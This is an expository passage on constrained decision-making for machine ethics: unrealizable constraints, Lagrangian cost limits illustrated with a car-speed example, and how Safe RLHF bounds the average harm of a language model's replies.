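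A constraint can also exclude every policy. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system *unrealizable* and advise the developer to reconsider the model or the moral requirements. They suggest settling conflicts between stakeholders by requiring a policy to satisfy all their principles at once, which makes it more likely that no policy qualifies. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, extends the framework to cases involving a moral community, a group whose members matter morally, but the system still searches for the best policy that satisfies a constraint.

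If at least one plan fits the budget, retrospection always selects one, because it picks the plan with the lowest non-acceptability. Kolker and colleagues present this as an advantage over the constrained framework, and it is one when a machine is already in an emergency. When a developer is testing a design, a result of "no solution" is more useful because it reveals a conflict that somebody can still resolve. A retrospective planner can give a similar warning if it reports non-acceptability along with its choice, since any figure above zero means that every plan is open to some objection. The machine could then ask a person before acting.

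### A limit on average cost works as a price

A veto and a budget can both be written as constraints, but they behave differently. A problem with a budget is a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the machine chooses the policy π that maximises expected reward R(π) while keeping expected cost C(π) within the budget d.

A common way to solve such problems is to combine reward and cost in one formula, the *Lagrangian*:

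L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the number of points that the machine loses for each unit of cost. The algorithm sets λ during training, so the designers don't have to choose it. The machine improves its policy for the current λ, and the algorithm then updates λ to max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is a small step size. This raises λ when the policy's cost C(π) is above the limit d and lowers it, to no less than zero, when the cost is below the limit.

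Suppose a car makes the same trip every day at one of three speeds, and the limit on the average penalty is 0.3.

| Speed | Minutes saved | Penalty | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | 6 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 10 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 0 |

The scores leave out the term λd, which is the same for all three speeds. If λ starts at 0, the car drives fast and exceeds the limit, so λ rises. When λ is above 10, the normal speed scores highest and keeps the car well within the limit, so λ falls again. λ settles near 10, where the fast and normal speeds score the same. The best policy is to drive fast on half the trips, which saves 8 minutes on average and exactly reaches the limit.

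A veto on any trip with a penalty above 0.3 would never allow driving fast, which has a penalty of 0.5. The average limit is compensatory across trips, so it allows fast driving on half the days because the careful trips lower the average penalty. Pedestrians on the fast days then bear a risk that the veto would rule out.

Suppose the car has a fourth speed, brisk, that saves 7.5 minutes with a penalty of 0.3 and meets the limit every day. The veto would select brisk. But at λ = 10 it scores only 4.5, so the car still alternates between normal and fast. No multiplier makes brisk the best choice, which is the blind spot of weighted sums again.

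An average limit has one advantage over a penalty weight that the designers fix in advance, because larger gains from violations don't automatically lead to more of them. Suppose driving fast came to save 20 minutes and the brisk option were unavailable. With a fixed weight of 10, the car would drive fast every day, because 20 − 5 is far more than 6 − 1. With a limit, further training would raise the weight to 35, and the average penalty would stay at 0.3. This protection lasts only as long as the weight can adjust. Once training ends, the car keeps its learned policy, and if the streets change, its average penalty can exceed the limit without anything correcting it.

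Designers can also use the multiplier to see what trade-off their limit implies. At λ = 10, raising the limit by 0.01 would save another 0.1 minutes per trip, a rate of ten minutes per unit of penalty. A team may find that its limit implies a rate it would never have agreed to.

If every policy exceeds the limit, λ keeps rising until the penalty outweighs everything else, and the machine moves towards the policy that exceeds the limit by the least. A linear program with the same constraint would have no solution. Two teams can therefore write the same constraint and get different behaviour in such cases, depending on how they solve it.

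### One reward or two

Developers of language models face the same choice between a single score and a separate limit. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that get a high reward. If annotators just pick the better response, the reward is a composite score in which helpfulness can offset some harm, at a rate that nobody chose explicitly.

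Safe RLHF uses separate models to score how helpful and how harmful a response is. Training maximises the helpfulness score while using a Lagrangian to limit the harm score. Comparing responses is not enough to set a cut-off, so somebody must also judge whether each response is harmful at all.

The limit still applies to an average. Suppose a clearly harmless reply has a cost of −1, a harmful one has a cost of 4, and the average must not exceed 0. The model can then give 20 harmful replies in every 100, because the other 80 offset them. Designers can prevent this offsetting by giving all harmless replies a cost of 0. With a limit of 0.01, at most one reply in 400 may then be harmful. To rule out a particular harmful reply, they need a filter that checks each reply before the model sends it, and that filter will misclassify some replies near the cut-off.

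*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies RLHF to self-driving cars. It trains a decision component under two moral theories, a utilitarian one that minimises casualties and a Kantian one that forbids using people merely as means, whatever the outcome. It reports that human supervision doesn't teach both theories equally well. A car that learns the Kantian rule only through finite rewards learns a large penalty that other rewards could outweigh, so an absolute rule would have to be a filter separate from the reward.

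A reward model also depends on what the people giving feedback are asked. *The Ethical Decision Head* cites a 2016 study by Bonnefon and colleagues, who found that people favour utilitarian outcomes in the abstract but resist them when they or their families are affected. A car whose reward model was trained on judgements about strangers could therefore drive differently from one whose reward model was trained on the judgements of passengers.
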